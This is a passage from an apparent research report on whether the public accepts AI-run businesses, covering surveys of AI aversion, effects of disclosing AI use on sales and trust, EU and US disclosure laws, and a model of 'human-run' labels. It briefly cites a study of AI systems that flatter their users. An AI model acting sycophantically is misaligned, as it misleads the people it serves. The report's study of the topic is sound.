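Another experiment tested the reverse by letting participants rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. When the researchers said that share prices depend on numerical indicators, reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41. When they said that feelings and intuition drive prices, it fell to 0.22. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. Li and colleagues found that people were less accepting of AI that looked or talked like a human, but Castelo and colleagues described only what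 the algorithm could do, without giving it a face or voice.

The fourfold gap for dating may be too large or too small because it comes from a Facebook advertising test. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that such tests do not assign advertisements to people at random. The platform's software picks an audience for each one, so the people who saw the human dating adviser may have differed from those who saw the algorithm. David Hardisty, one of the researchers, told UBC Sauder that nobody should draw broad lessons from a single Facebook study. The stock index experiment did not use advertisements and supports the same explanation.

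### Capability and personal treatment

A much larger body of evidence points to a different explanation. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues proposed that people prefer an AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

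When both conditions held, people preferred the AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred the human by a wider margin (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports, for example, that people tend to prefer an AI's forecast of a product's sales. But they are reluctant to let an AI diagnose skin cancer, even where it is as good as a doctor, because they want the doctor to consider them as individuals.

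Meeting one condition without the other gained the AI nothing. The supplement to the meta-analysis gives results for each combination after the removal of eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

An AI matchmaker that proved better than any human would move from the bottom right of this table to the top right, where people are no more favorable toward AI. If that is correct, better performance would do little to make people accept AI-run businesses in personal trades. But the top right figure comes from only 14 samples.

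Qin and colleagues also tested something close to Castelo's explanation. They had 13 people rate 93 kinds of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. Neither rating predicted where people preferred AI. Where the AI seemed capable, people were about as willing to use it for emotional tasks as for unemotional ones. This weakens Castelo's explanation but doesn't refute it, since a task can require logic and still be a matter of taste. The 2019 experiments are also among the pooled studies, so the two explanations partly cover the same data.

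The meta-analysis includes no studies from after 2022, so it covers almost none of the period in which ordinary people have talked to capable chatbots. Outside raters, rather than the participants, judged how capable the AI seemed. Results also varied so much that, even with a capable AI and an impersonal task, the researchers would expect most new studies to find effects between −0.14 and 0.67. An AI-run business with both advantages could therefore still meet some aversion.

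Film recommendations are harder for the theory to explain. MIT Sloan lists them among the tasks that seem too personal for AI, yet Castelo and colleagues mention Netflix's recommendations as an algorithm that people already find convenient. Familiarity may explain this. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* proposes that people are partly biased against whichever option is unusual in a given setting, human or algorithm. If so, aversion to AI matchmakers would fade as they became common, while Qin's account implies that it would last as long as people wanted personal treatment.

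The economy may matter as well. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment. This fits the worries about jobs in recent American surveys, and suggests that people would be less willing to accept an AI-run business in a recession.

### What makes an AI matchmaker less acceptable

A survey of 589 US adults suggests that dating differs from finance for reasons other than a bad partner doing more harm than a bad investment. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about 100 uses of AI. Each participant rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each use received about 70 ratings. Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability.

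Relying exclusively on AI to find and select a romantic partner scored 2.65. Letting AI make financial decisions on one's behalf, including buying and selling stocks, scored exactly 4, the neutral point. Almost equal shares of respondents called the two uses risky.

Eriksson and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a use's score from the share of people who ticked each quality. For personal uses, the weight on "unnatural" is −1.59, so a use that everybody called unnatural would score 1.59 points lower than one that nobody did, other things being equal. Multiplying each quality's weight by the difference in its share between the two uses shows how much that quality contributes to the gap in their predicted scores.

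| Quality | AI matchmaker | AI share trader | Weight | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural | 61% | 11% | −1.59 | 0.80 |
| Creates benefit | 26% | 42% | 2.72 | 0.44 |
| Dishonest | 29% | 15% | −1.16 | 0.16 |
| Risky | 75% | 78% | −1.04 | −0.03 |
| Reduces accountability | 29% | 28% | −0.11 | 0.00 |

The formula predicts a gap of 1.36 points, and the actual gap is 1.35. Unnaturalness accounts for more than half of the gap, and risk accounts for none of it. But Castelo and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when more was at stake. Risk also helps explain why, in Eriksson's survey, an automatic grocery order, which 16% called risky, scored 2.31 points higher than a driverless car, which 94% called risky.

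Across all 100 uses, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in average scores, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. These figures probably overstate the theory's success, because people who dislike a use may say it has every bad quality listed. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged the answers of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the five qualities then explained 46.6%. Calling something unnatural may also be little more than a way of expressing dislike. The matchmaking question included the word "exclusively", which makes it more extreme than the question about stocks.

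Ideas of what is natural in courtship have changed before. An interviewee discussing the history of dating technology told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that choosing a partner through chance encounters and personal taste is a recent idea, which emerged in the West in the 18th and 19th centuries. The stigma around online dating has largely faded, and people have become more comfortable searching for a partner by set criteria. People who now think an AI matchmaker is unnatural may get used to it too.

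### Dating companies in 2025 and 2026

In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 66% of Americans said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). By comparison, 70% accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for financial crimes. Resistance to AI in dating was high even though many people had by then seen an AI write a poem or discuss somebody's feelings, which should have made AI more welcome there if the stock index experiment is a guide.

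Single people are more relaxed about AI that helps them write than about AI in romantic relationships. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026 for *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026). Roughly 64% said AI helps them improve a profile, start a conversation or keep one going, as Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports. But 47% had a negative view of AI in romantic relationships, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Survey*, and two in five would refuse to date somebody who used an AI companion app. Match Group sells the kind of AI features its respondents liked, so it has a commercial interest in how the survey is interpreted.

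The Indian dating company Aisle found a similar split among 8,240 urban singles. According to FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026), 51.2% ran their messages through AI before sending them, while 64.2% still trusted their own instincts over the chatbot. But in Eriksson's survey, using AI to make a dating profile more attractive or successful scored 3.23, and 84% called it dishonest.

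Dating companies are giving AI a larger role than customers say they want. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes dating apps turning to AI as their user numbers fall. At an event for one new app, Known, guests each received an envelope naming the person its AI matchmaker had chosen for them. Bumble has introduced an AI dating assistant called Bee, and the head of Hinge resigned in 2025 to start an app that relies more on AI.

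These launches don't yet show that customers will accept an AI matchmaker. A failure wouldn't prove that customers reject one either, because many people dislike dating apps in general. Rasmussen Reports' July 2026 poll, *Most Still Don’t Care for Dating Apps*, found that most Americans don't have a favourable view of them.

InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, notes that every major dating app already used some kind of matching algorithm before the current AI boom. Millions of people have therefore let software decide whom they see, presumably including many who would tell Pew that AI should have no such role. They may not think of the algorithm as AI, or may accept it because they make the final choice themselves. An AI that set a dating app's prices, wrote its advertisements and handled its complaints would be even less noticeable. In dating, people seem to object mainly to AI that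 openly chooses a partner or acts as one, and an AI could run a dating company without offering either.

### Money, trust and the regulator

People seem more open to AI in finance than in dating, but they are still lukewarm about it. Eriksson's respondents rated AI that manages personal finances 4.25 on average, only slightly above neutral, and 79% called it risky. An average near 4 can also hide a split between people who are comfortable with the idea and people who reject it.

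AI does have one advantage over a human financial adviser, because clients may be less likely to refuse its good advice for fear of being cheated. Economists call that kind of refusal betrayal aversion. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried the same risk of betrayal. That risk made participants significantly less willing to delegate to a human, which cut their later earnings by 20%, but they showed no such aversion to the algorithm. Similarly, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants suspected a bank's AI compliance officer of ulterior motives less than they suspected a human one.

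Public tolerance also depends heavily on whether the AI works for customers or judges them. Few people in the Rutgers survey would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a loan. A bank could therefore meet little resistance when its AI invests a client's savings but a great deal when it rejects the client's mortgage application. MIT Sloan describes a similar difference in hiring, where recruiters may see sorting CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while applicants consider it very personal.

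A company that offers automated investment advice, often called robo-advice, still answers to the regulator. In the United States, a firm that gives investment advice for pay generally has to register as an investment adviser, and it owes its clients the same duties whether a person or a program picks the investments. Funds work in a similar way. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in 2017, used a model running on IBM's Watson to choose American shares, while a registered advisory firm was legally responsible for the fund.

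Eriksson's figures give little support to the idea that people accept AI in finance because somebody is accountable for it. Accountability barely affected people's judgements of personal uses of AI, and about as many people thought that AI would reduce it in share trading as in matchmaking. It had a clearer effect on judgements of organisations' uses of AI, which include most of an AI manager's decisions.

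### The manager's own decisions

An AI-run business in any trade would have to handle staff and complaints. Eriksson and colleagues asked about several of these tasks separately.

| Management task | Acceptability (1–7) | Say it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up work schedules | 5.70 | 37% |
| Customer service without human involvement | 5.12 | 55% |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 | 32% |
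| Managing salary payments | 4.22 | 60% |
| Performance reviews and promotions | 3.64 | 64% |
| Deciding pay and rewards | 3.58 | 66% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 68% |

Hiring scored almost as low as matchmaking. An AI-run hardware shop could therefore sell goods that raise no objection and still hire staff, which the public finds about as unacceptable as AI matchmaking. Monitoring staff, which Andon Labs' own founder found dystopian when Luna did it, scored above neutral. The respondents were members of the public, though, and employees monitored on camera might answer differently.

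A human front could relieve some of the worry about accountability, but probably not enough to bring AI hiring up to a neutral score. In the formula for organisations, the weight on reduced accountability is −0.99. If nobody thought that AI hiring reduced accountability, its predicted score would rise by about 0.67 points, to 3.4, which is still below neutral. Concerns that AI hiring is unnatural and risky count for more. This is a rough guide, because the formula compares different uses of AI and doesn't track what happens when a company changes its practice. Letting a person review the AI's choices might help more, since the low score was for hiring without any human review.

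### Predictions for other trades

The same factors give a rough prediction of public tolerance in trades where no AI-run business has yet tested it. There is little direct evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and classed only ten as being about business.

The numbers in the table below come from Eriksson and colleagues. The words are inferences, except for the low capability for dating, which is based on experiments by Castelo and colleagues. Stakes are the share of people who called the nearest use of AI risky, and moral weight is the share who called it unnatural. The last column assumes that the AI manages the company and also does the trade's central work.

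| Trade | Nearest use (acceptability, 1–7) | Perceived capability | Need for personal treatment | Stakes | Moral weight | Visibility of the AI | Predicted resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Automatic grocery orders (5.74) | High | Low | 16% | 6% | Low | Low |
| Business-to-business services | Tedious tasks such as data entry (5.40) | High | Low | 23% | 9% | Low | Low |
| Investment | Trading stocks (4.00) | Medium | Medium | 78% | 11% | Medium | Medium |
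| Transport | Driverless car (3.43) | Medium | Low | 94% | 28% | High | Medium |
| Therapy | AI psychologist (3.14) | Medium | High | 81% | 42% | High | High |
| Dating | Choosing a partner (2.65) | Low | High | 75% | 61% | Medium | High |
| Childcare | Childcare robot (1.89) | Low | High | 86% | 78% | High | High |

The retail prediction is the most relevant to the first AI-run shops, but it rests on figures about an AI that orders groceries for the customer. A shop's AI works for the seller and may try to charge more. Automated customer service is a closer match, and its score of 5.12 is still well above neutral. It was also the use of AI that people had experienced most. Some shops also sell personal advice, and a customer choosing a wedding dress may care much more than one buying screws about having a human assistant.

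The evidence is weakest for business-to-business services, because the survey asked the general public, while the buyers would be companies that mostly compare price and reliability. AI fraud detection, which one firm might also sell to another, scored 5.60. But Friis and Riley found that people rejected AI as a replacement for fraud examiners, perhaps because losing an occupation sounds more drastic than using a tool that detects fraud. The main opponents of an AI-run company that serves other businesses might be outsiders affected by its clients' decisions. For example, an AI-run recruitment agency could please employers but anger the applicants it turned down.

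Attitudes could change the most in transport. Nearly everyone called a driverless car risky, but only 28% called it unnatural and 3% dishonest, so most of the objection appears to be about performance, and a good safety record should reduce it. This would not extend to passenger planes without human pilots, which scored 1.94 and which 58% of people called unnatural. An AI-run bus company that employed human drivers would avoid most of this concern.

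Opinion on therapy is more divided than the table suggests. Relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis scored 4.25, more than a point above relying on an AI psychologist as one's main source of help. In Pew's 2025 survey, 46% of Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support. An AI-run company that sold occasional support might therefore meet only medium resistance, but one that offered to replace a therapist would meet more. Some US states have already restricted AI therapy.

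Childcare is the clearest case for expecting high resistance if robots look after the children. If human carers do that and an AI runs the business, resistance is more likely to be medium. Parents would deal mostly with people they knew, but some would want to know who had hired those people, and AI hiring is unpopular even for jobs that don't involve children.

The visibility column is the least certain, because companies can influence it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often preferred an algorithm's estimates and forecasts to a person's, but noted that companies selling algorithmic advice work hard to present it as human. The clothing retailer Stitch Fix used both algorithms and human judgement to choose what to send its customers, and drew attention to the human part by putting a personal note from a stylist in each shipment. An AI-run retailer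 could do the same with a friendly shop assistant, and its customers might never ask who chose the stock.

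## What happens when customers are told

Customers who never ask who chose the stock can still find out. The law may require the business to tell them, the business may choose to, a journalist or former employee may make it public, or they may guess. A business can choose the wording and timing of its own notice, but not those of a news story. Researchers have mostly tested notices about smaller matters than who manages a company, such as whether a caller is a machine or an AI made an advertisement. Their results give a rough idea of what an AI-run business would lose by being open.

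### Sales calls in 2019

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a machine cut purchases by more than 79.7%. By these figures, chatbots that were disclosed at the start sold about 20% as much as proficient salespeople, slightly less than the 25% that inexperienced ones sold.

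Once customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, they were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Sales fell less if the chatbot identified itself later in the call, perhaps because customers had by then heard how well it worked. They also fell less among customers with more experience of AI. Most Americans now have some, so the same notice would probably reduce sales less today. People who walk into a shop also usually want something from it, so they have more reason to stay than someone who gets an unwanted sales call and can hang up at once. The 79.7% figure therefore shows how badly customers could react to a surprise in 2019, but it is a poor forecast for an AI-run shop in 2026.

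### Labels on advertisements, projects and car reviews

More recent field studies find smaller losses, though still large enough to worry a business. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research in which advertisements made entirely by generative AI drew up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. Telling people that AI had made the advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%, a figure that The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes to a field test. If both figures applied to one advertisement, labelling it would leave it with about 18% fewer clicks than a human-made one.

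The crowdfunding site Kickstarter shows how people respond to disclosure when they are deciding whether to pay, rather than whether to click. In August 2023, it began requiring creators to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used keywords to identify projects that involved AI, and compared how their results changed after the rule with how other projects' results changed. The rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, so the average amount per backer fell by about a fifth.

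The comparison assumes that AI projects and other projects would have changed in the same way without the rule. They may not have, because in 2023 generative AI also made it easy to start a poor project, and Americans became much more concerned about AI. Either of these could explain some of the 39.8%.

Wang and Liang also found that the loss was greater for projects that relied more on AI, which is a bad sign for a business managed entirely by AI. To see why, they ran four more experiments using edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures. Heavy use of AI made the creator seem less competent. Detailed and sincere explanations helped, while very upbeat ones made people suspect that the creator was exaggerating what the AI could do. A business that has to disclose that an AI manages it would therefore do better to explain exactly what the AI decides than to praise the AI.

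*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports the largest recent experiment, run on a car-selling website in Asia where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 152,634 shoppers into seven groups of about 22,000. One group saw no summary of other customers' reviews. The other six saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, with an AI label, a human label or no label. The table gives the number of cars each of the six groups bought.

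| Content of the summary | No label | "Human Editor-Generated" | "AI-Generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | 70 | 97 | 38 |
| Strengths only | 85 | 110 | 87 |

When a summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label cut purchases by nearly half, from 70 to 38. These counts are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The label also made shoppers more likely to ask for a consultation with a dealer, which they did for 3.0% of the cars they looked at, up from 2.5%. When a summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases. A general dislike of AI would not produce this pattern. Choi and colleagues think that shoppers found the AI-labelled summary more credible because they assumed an AI had gone through all the reviews systematically. On this account, shoppers took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously, so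 more of them enquired but fewer bought.

Other studies find that a label does little harm, or even some good. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* combined a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment, and found that disclosing ChatGPT's part in an advertisement improved the response. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduced readers' trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had few other effects. For visual art, the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* found that knowing about the AI had only small effects on viewers' sensory and emotional responses, and a moderate effect on how much meaning and knowledge they found in the work.

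How much a label lowers trust seems to depend partly on how much it surprises people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers showed participants one of three notices about an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A notice saying only that it was an AI did not measurably change their opinions of it (every effect was below d = 0.08), presumably because they already knew. Notices that it tended to flatter reduced their trust in it by up to d = 0.18. Customers assume that a person runs a shop, so a notice that an AI manages it would surprise them, at least until such shops became common.

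### The risk of being found out

If disclosing AI use loses customers' trust, a business might prefer to say nothing. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how admitting to using AI at work affects trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softening the disclosure didn't prevent the loss, even when it said a human had reviewed the AI's work. An AI-run business could therefore still lose trust even if it assured customers that a human approves everything.

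Exposure by somebody else was worse than any of these admissions. Schilke and Reimann suggest in their own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), that openness may be the better policy for this reason. But that depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that an honest notice reduces customers' trust by 18% and that exposure would reduce it by 30%, a figure invented for this example. A firm that cared only about trust would then stay silent if the chance of exposure were below 60%, since 60% of 30 is 18.

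A shop with staff would struggle to hide that an AI runs it. The employees know who sends their instructions, and one who has been dismissed has little reason to keep the secret. Suppliers and job applicants may also work it out, as the painter of Luna's mural did. An online seller with one owner and no employees has far fewer people who could expose it. The businesses with the least human involvement would therefore be the most tempted to hide their AI manager, although the public may most want to know about these businesses.

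In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied why people lose trust in someone who admits to using AI. They found that the person first seems to be departing from the normal way of working, then seems less committed to the job, and finally seems less authentic, so that the work no longer appears to reflect the person's own judgement. In one of their examples, a human resources manager shortlists candidates with ChatGPT, and her colleagues may feel that she has avoided using her own judgement.

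Only part of this explanation carries over to an AI-run business. Having an AI manage a company is unusual now, but it would seem less so as more companies did it. Doubts about commitment and authenticity arise because a person seems to have dodged their own work, which an AI that openly manages a shop isn't doing. The shop's owner might seem to be dodging work, though, especially if customers had thought the owner ran it.

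Lying about AI is riskier than silence, because a shop that says nothing about its manager can later say that nobody asked, while one that advertised itself as "run by real people" can't. *AI-washing* (2025) compared firms that falsely denied using AI with firms that truthfully said they didn't use it. When consumers knew the facts, they viewed the lying firms far less favourably (d = 0.97) and were much less willing to buy from them (d = 0.78). Both effects are large by the usual standards, but some of the gap may reflect dislike of AI rather than of the lie, because the honest firms didn't use AI.

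### What customers guess

*Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Gallup, 2026) reports a survey by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup in which 79% of Americans said they had seen an advertisement in the past 30 days that looked as if AI had made it. Some will have been wrong, but a mistaken guess can affect a sale as much as a correct one. Forty-nine percent disapproved of businesses using AI to create advertisements, 19% approved, and the rest were neutral.

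When businesses clearly disclosed their use of AI in advertising, people accepted some uses but not others. 75% found it acceptable for AI to help employees brainstorm or write early drafts, and 53% accepted AI making the final text, images or video, but 62% thought it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI. Adults under 30 were the most critical, with 66% taking a negative view of AI in advertising, compared with 38% of those aged 45 to 59. An AI-run business that sells to young adults may have the most to lose from revealing that an AI manages it. The survey is about advertising, though, and people who dislike an AI-generated face in an advertisement may not mind software choosing where the advertisement appears.

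Customers also respond differently when they only suspect that AI was used. *AI in disguise* analysed 116 million clicks on display advertisements from more than 7,000 advertisers. Advertisements with AI-generated images did better than those with human-made images, but only if the AI images did not look like AI. Suspicion apparently affects customers much as a label would, and advertisers can avoid it by producing better images.

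Customers have much less to go on when they guess whether an AI manages a business. In the first AI-run businesses, the main clues were strange purchases, which more capable agents will make less often. Once AI-run shops are as well stocked as their neighbours, most customers will only be able to tell them apart if they see a notice or someone tells them.

### What disclosure laws reveal

The broadest disclosure law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. A business in the EU therefore could not use the late disclosure that lessened the negative effect in Luo's experiment. Providers must also mark AI-generated content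 in a machine-readable form, and businesses that use AI must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents that negotiate, manage correspondence or make purchases. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A line in the terms and conditions or a general statement that a website uses AI isn't enough. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

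At Andon Café in Stockholm, Mona would have to identify itself as an AI to a supplier it emailed or a barista it sent instructions. A customer who orders from that barista has no direct contact with Mona, so has no right to be told. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the rule doesn't cover AI working solely in the background. The guidelines also exempt AI-drafted replies if a human who is the customer's main contact properly reviews and sends them. An AI could therefore choose a European café's menu, prices and staff without any customer being told.

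The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the AI system and offers or uses it under its own name. Andon Labs would probably count as the provider of its own agents. If a shopkeeper rented a ready-made manager from a platform, the platform would normally have to build in the disclosure. Article 26 of the Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This matters more to job applicants than to shoppers, because the Act treats AI used in hiring as high-risk.

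California's bot law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An AI that sold sound products under a human name and described them truthfully might not break this law, because it would deceive customers only about itself. Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke explain in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. That definition probably excludes Luna's corded telephone and any agent that sets prices without writing to customers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have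 amended the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

New York has two laws on more specific practices. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a synthetic performer, a digital figure that looks like a human performer but is not a recognisable real person. Since November 2025, the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required sellers, with some exceptions, to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price.

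The pricing notice comes closest to revealing a management decision, but it would not reliably show who runs the business. A supermarket chain with thousands of human managers must display it if it personalises prices, while an AI-run shop that charges everybody the same doesn't have to.

| Rule | What triggers it | What people learn | Does it reveal an AI manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, direct interaction | An AI communicates with a person | They are dealing with an AI, and whom it acts for | Not to customers served by humans |
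| EU, content | AI generates or alters content | The image, sound or text is artificial | No |
| California, bots | A bot deceives somebody online to make a sale | The account is a bot | No |
| New York, performers | A synthetic performer appears in an advertisement | The performer isn't real | No |
| New York, pricing | An algorithm uses personal data to set a price | How the seller set that price | No, only one of its possible decisions |

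In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans wanted companies to disclose AI decisions about customers, but these laws would require little of that disclosure. Advertisers are pressing for even fewer labels. MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* reports that the IAB, an advertising trade body, recommends disclosing AI only where there is a material risk of misleading people, and warns that too many labels cause "label fatigue". By that standard, an AI-run shop could argue that customers who receive what they paid for have not been misled about anything that matters.

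### Vermont's label for genetically modified food

Businesses tend to fear that the public will read a compulsory label as a warning and turn against them. Food companies made this argument against labels for genetically modified ingredients. In July 2016 Vermont became the first US state to make such labels compulsory, with wording such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the rule within weeks, but by then the labels were on many products.

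Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys of Vermonters from before and after the state required labels with surveys of people elsewhere in the United States. Opposition to genetically modified food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. They suggest that a simple label gives people a sense of control, which makes a risk seem smaller. Some large food companies had begun using the labels nationwide, so people in the comparison group may have seen them too. If the labels also reassured those people, the true effect was larger than 19%.

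This result can be consistent with the experiments in which labels reduced clicks and sales, because they measured different things. Kolodinsky and Lusk asked whether people opposed the technology in the food supply, which is close to asking whether they would tolerate it. The advertising and car experiments measured whether people clicked or bought, which is closer to measuring avoidance. A label can reduce both sales and opposition, because somebody who can easily avoid a product has less reason to want it banned. An AI-run business that gives clear notice might therefore lose some customers but face less public opposition.

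The result might not carry over to AI-run businesses. By 2016 Americans had been eating genetically modified ingredients for about 20 years, mostly without noticing, and the label appeared on brands they already knew. A notice about an AI manager would concern a newer technology and, for now, unfamiliar businesses. Vermont's legislators also passed the labelling law after a long public campaign, so the labels gave many residents something they had asked for. A label that followed a scandal about secret AI managers might look more like an admission of guilt.

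People also object to modified food and AI-run businesses for different reasons. Much of the worry about modified food was about personal health, and a label lets people protect themselves by not eating the product. A label on an AI-run shop doesn't protect someone who fears losing a job to AI, because that person is affected by where everybody else shops. Vermont's experience therefore gives more reason to hope that labels would ease objections to being deceived or denied a choice than objections to what AI-run businesses might do to employment.

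### How "human-run" labels could expose everybody else

Even if no law forces AI-run businesses to identify themselves, their competitors might expose them indirectly. Food companies put "non-GMO" labels on their products well before Vermont passed its GMO labeling law, and human-run shops could similarly advertise that people manage them. If enough of them did so, customers would start to wonder whether shops without a label were run by AI. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory in 1981.

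In a hypothetical town with 100 similar shops, people run 80 and AI runs 20. Customers know these proportions but can't tell which shops are which. They would pay $10 for an item from a human-run shop and $8 for the same item from an AI-run one. Without labels, they pay the average of $9.60 (80% of $10 plus 20% of $8). A label proving that a shop is human-run would let it charge $10, or 40 cents more per item.

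Each time a human-run shop adopts the label, AI-run shops make up a larger share of the unlabelled shops. Customers then pay less at unlabelled shops, so the remaining human-run shops have more to gain from a label.

| Human-run shops with the label | Shops without it | AI-run share of those without | Price without the label | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | $9.60 | $0.40 |
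| 40 | 60 | 33% | $9.33 | $0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| 79 | 21 | 95% | $8.10 | $1.90 |

Once all 80 human-run shops have the label, customers know that AI runs every shop without one, so they pay those shops $8. The AI-run shops have disclosed nothing, and no law has required them to.

The process may not start if labels are costly. Suppose inspections and paperwork add 50 cents to the cost of each item. The first shop would gain only 40 cents, so it wouldn't adopt the label. But if more than 20 human-run shops adopted it together, AI would run over a quarter of the unlabelled shops, the gain would exceed 50 cents, and the other human-run shops would follow. A trade association or a large chain could therefore start the process.

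Labels are also worth little while AI-run businesses are rare. If AI ran only two of the 100 shops, customers would pay $9.96 without any label, and a label would add only 4 cents. This is roughly the situation today, and may be why a shop that advertised its human manager would seem a little odd. If AI ran 50 of the 100 shops, the first label would be worth a dollar. Voluntary labels are therefore likely to appear only after AI-run businesses have taken a good share of the trade.

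The $2 difference is an assumption. It would be zero in trades where customers don't care who is in charge, and nobody there would pay for a label. The car experiment gives some reason to think that a human label can be valuable. Across both kinds of summary, shoppers bought 207 cars when the label credited a human editor and 155 when there was no label. But crediting a person with writing advice may appeal to buyers more than crediting a person with ordering the stock.

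If the 20 AI-run shops also labelled themselves human-run and nobody checked, customers would learn nothing from the label and the price would return to $9.60 everywhere. Laws against false advertising would deter some of these shops, as would the damage that *AI-washing* found when consumers learn of a lie, but both work only if somebody discovers the truth. No laboratory test, like the one for modified genes in food, can reveal that a person who claims to make a shop's decisions is a front for an AI.

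Labels also fail if customers don't notice them or draw no conclusion from their absence. In the shopping experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with the help of a conversational AI, and could then keep the product or take a dollar instead. In one version, the AI tried to persuade people and explicit labels disclosed this, but these people kept their products about as often as everyone else. When the researchers later explained the manipulation fully, the share who kept the product fell by 5 percentage points, about the same drop as among people who had seen no label. People had apparently learned very little from the labels. In the imaginary town, if only one customer in four paid attention to labels, the first label would be worth about 10 cents per item instead of 40.

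A missing label is harder to notice than one on display. A customer has to know that the label exists, remember that most similar shops display it, and conclude that this shop probably couldn't get it. People who were already opposed to AI might do this every time they shopped. Most others would do it only if the label were as familiar as a hygiene rating on a restaurant door.

A certifier would also have to tell AI-run shops from AI-assisted ones. Checking how often a shopkeeper overrules the software could cost a small shop more than it would earn from having the label. If honest shops went without the label because they couldn't afford the inspection or weren't sure they would pass, customers could no longer assume that an unlabelled shop was AI-run.

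## How many customers an AI-run business would lose, and how many it can afford to

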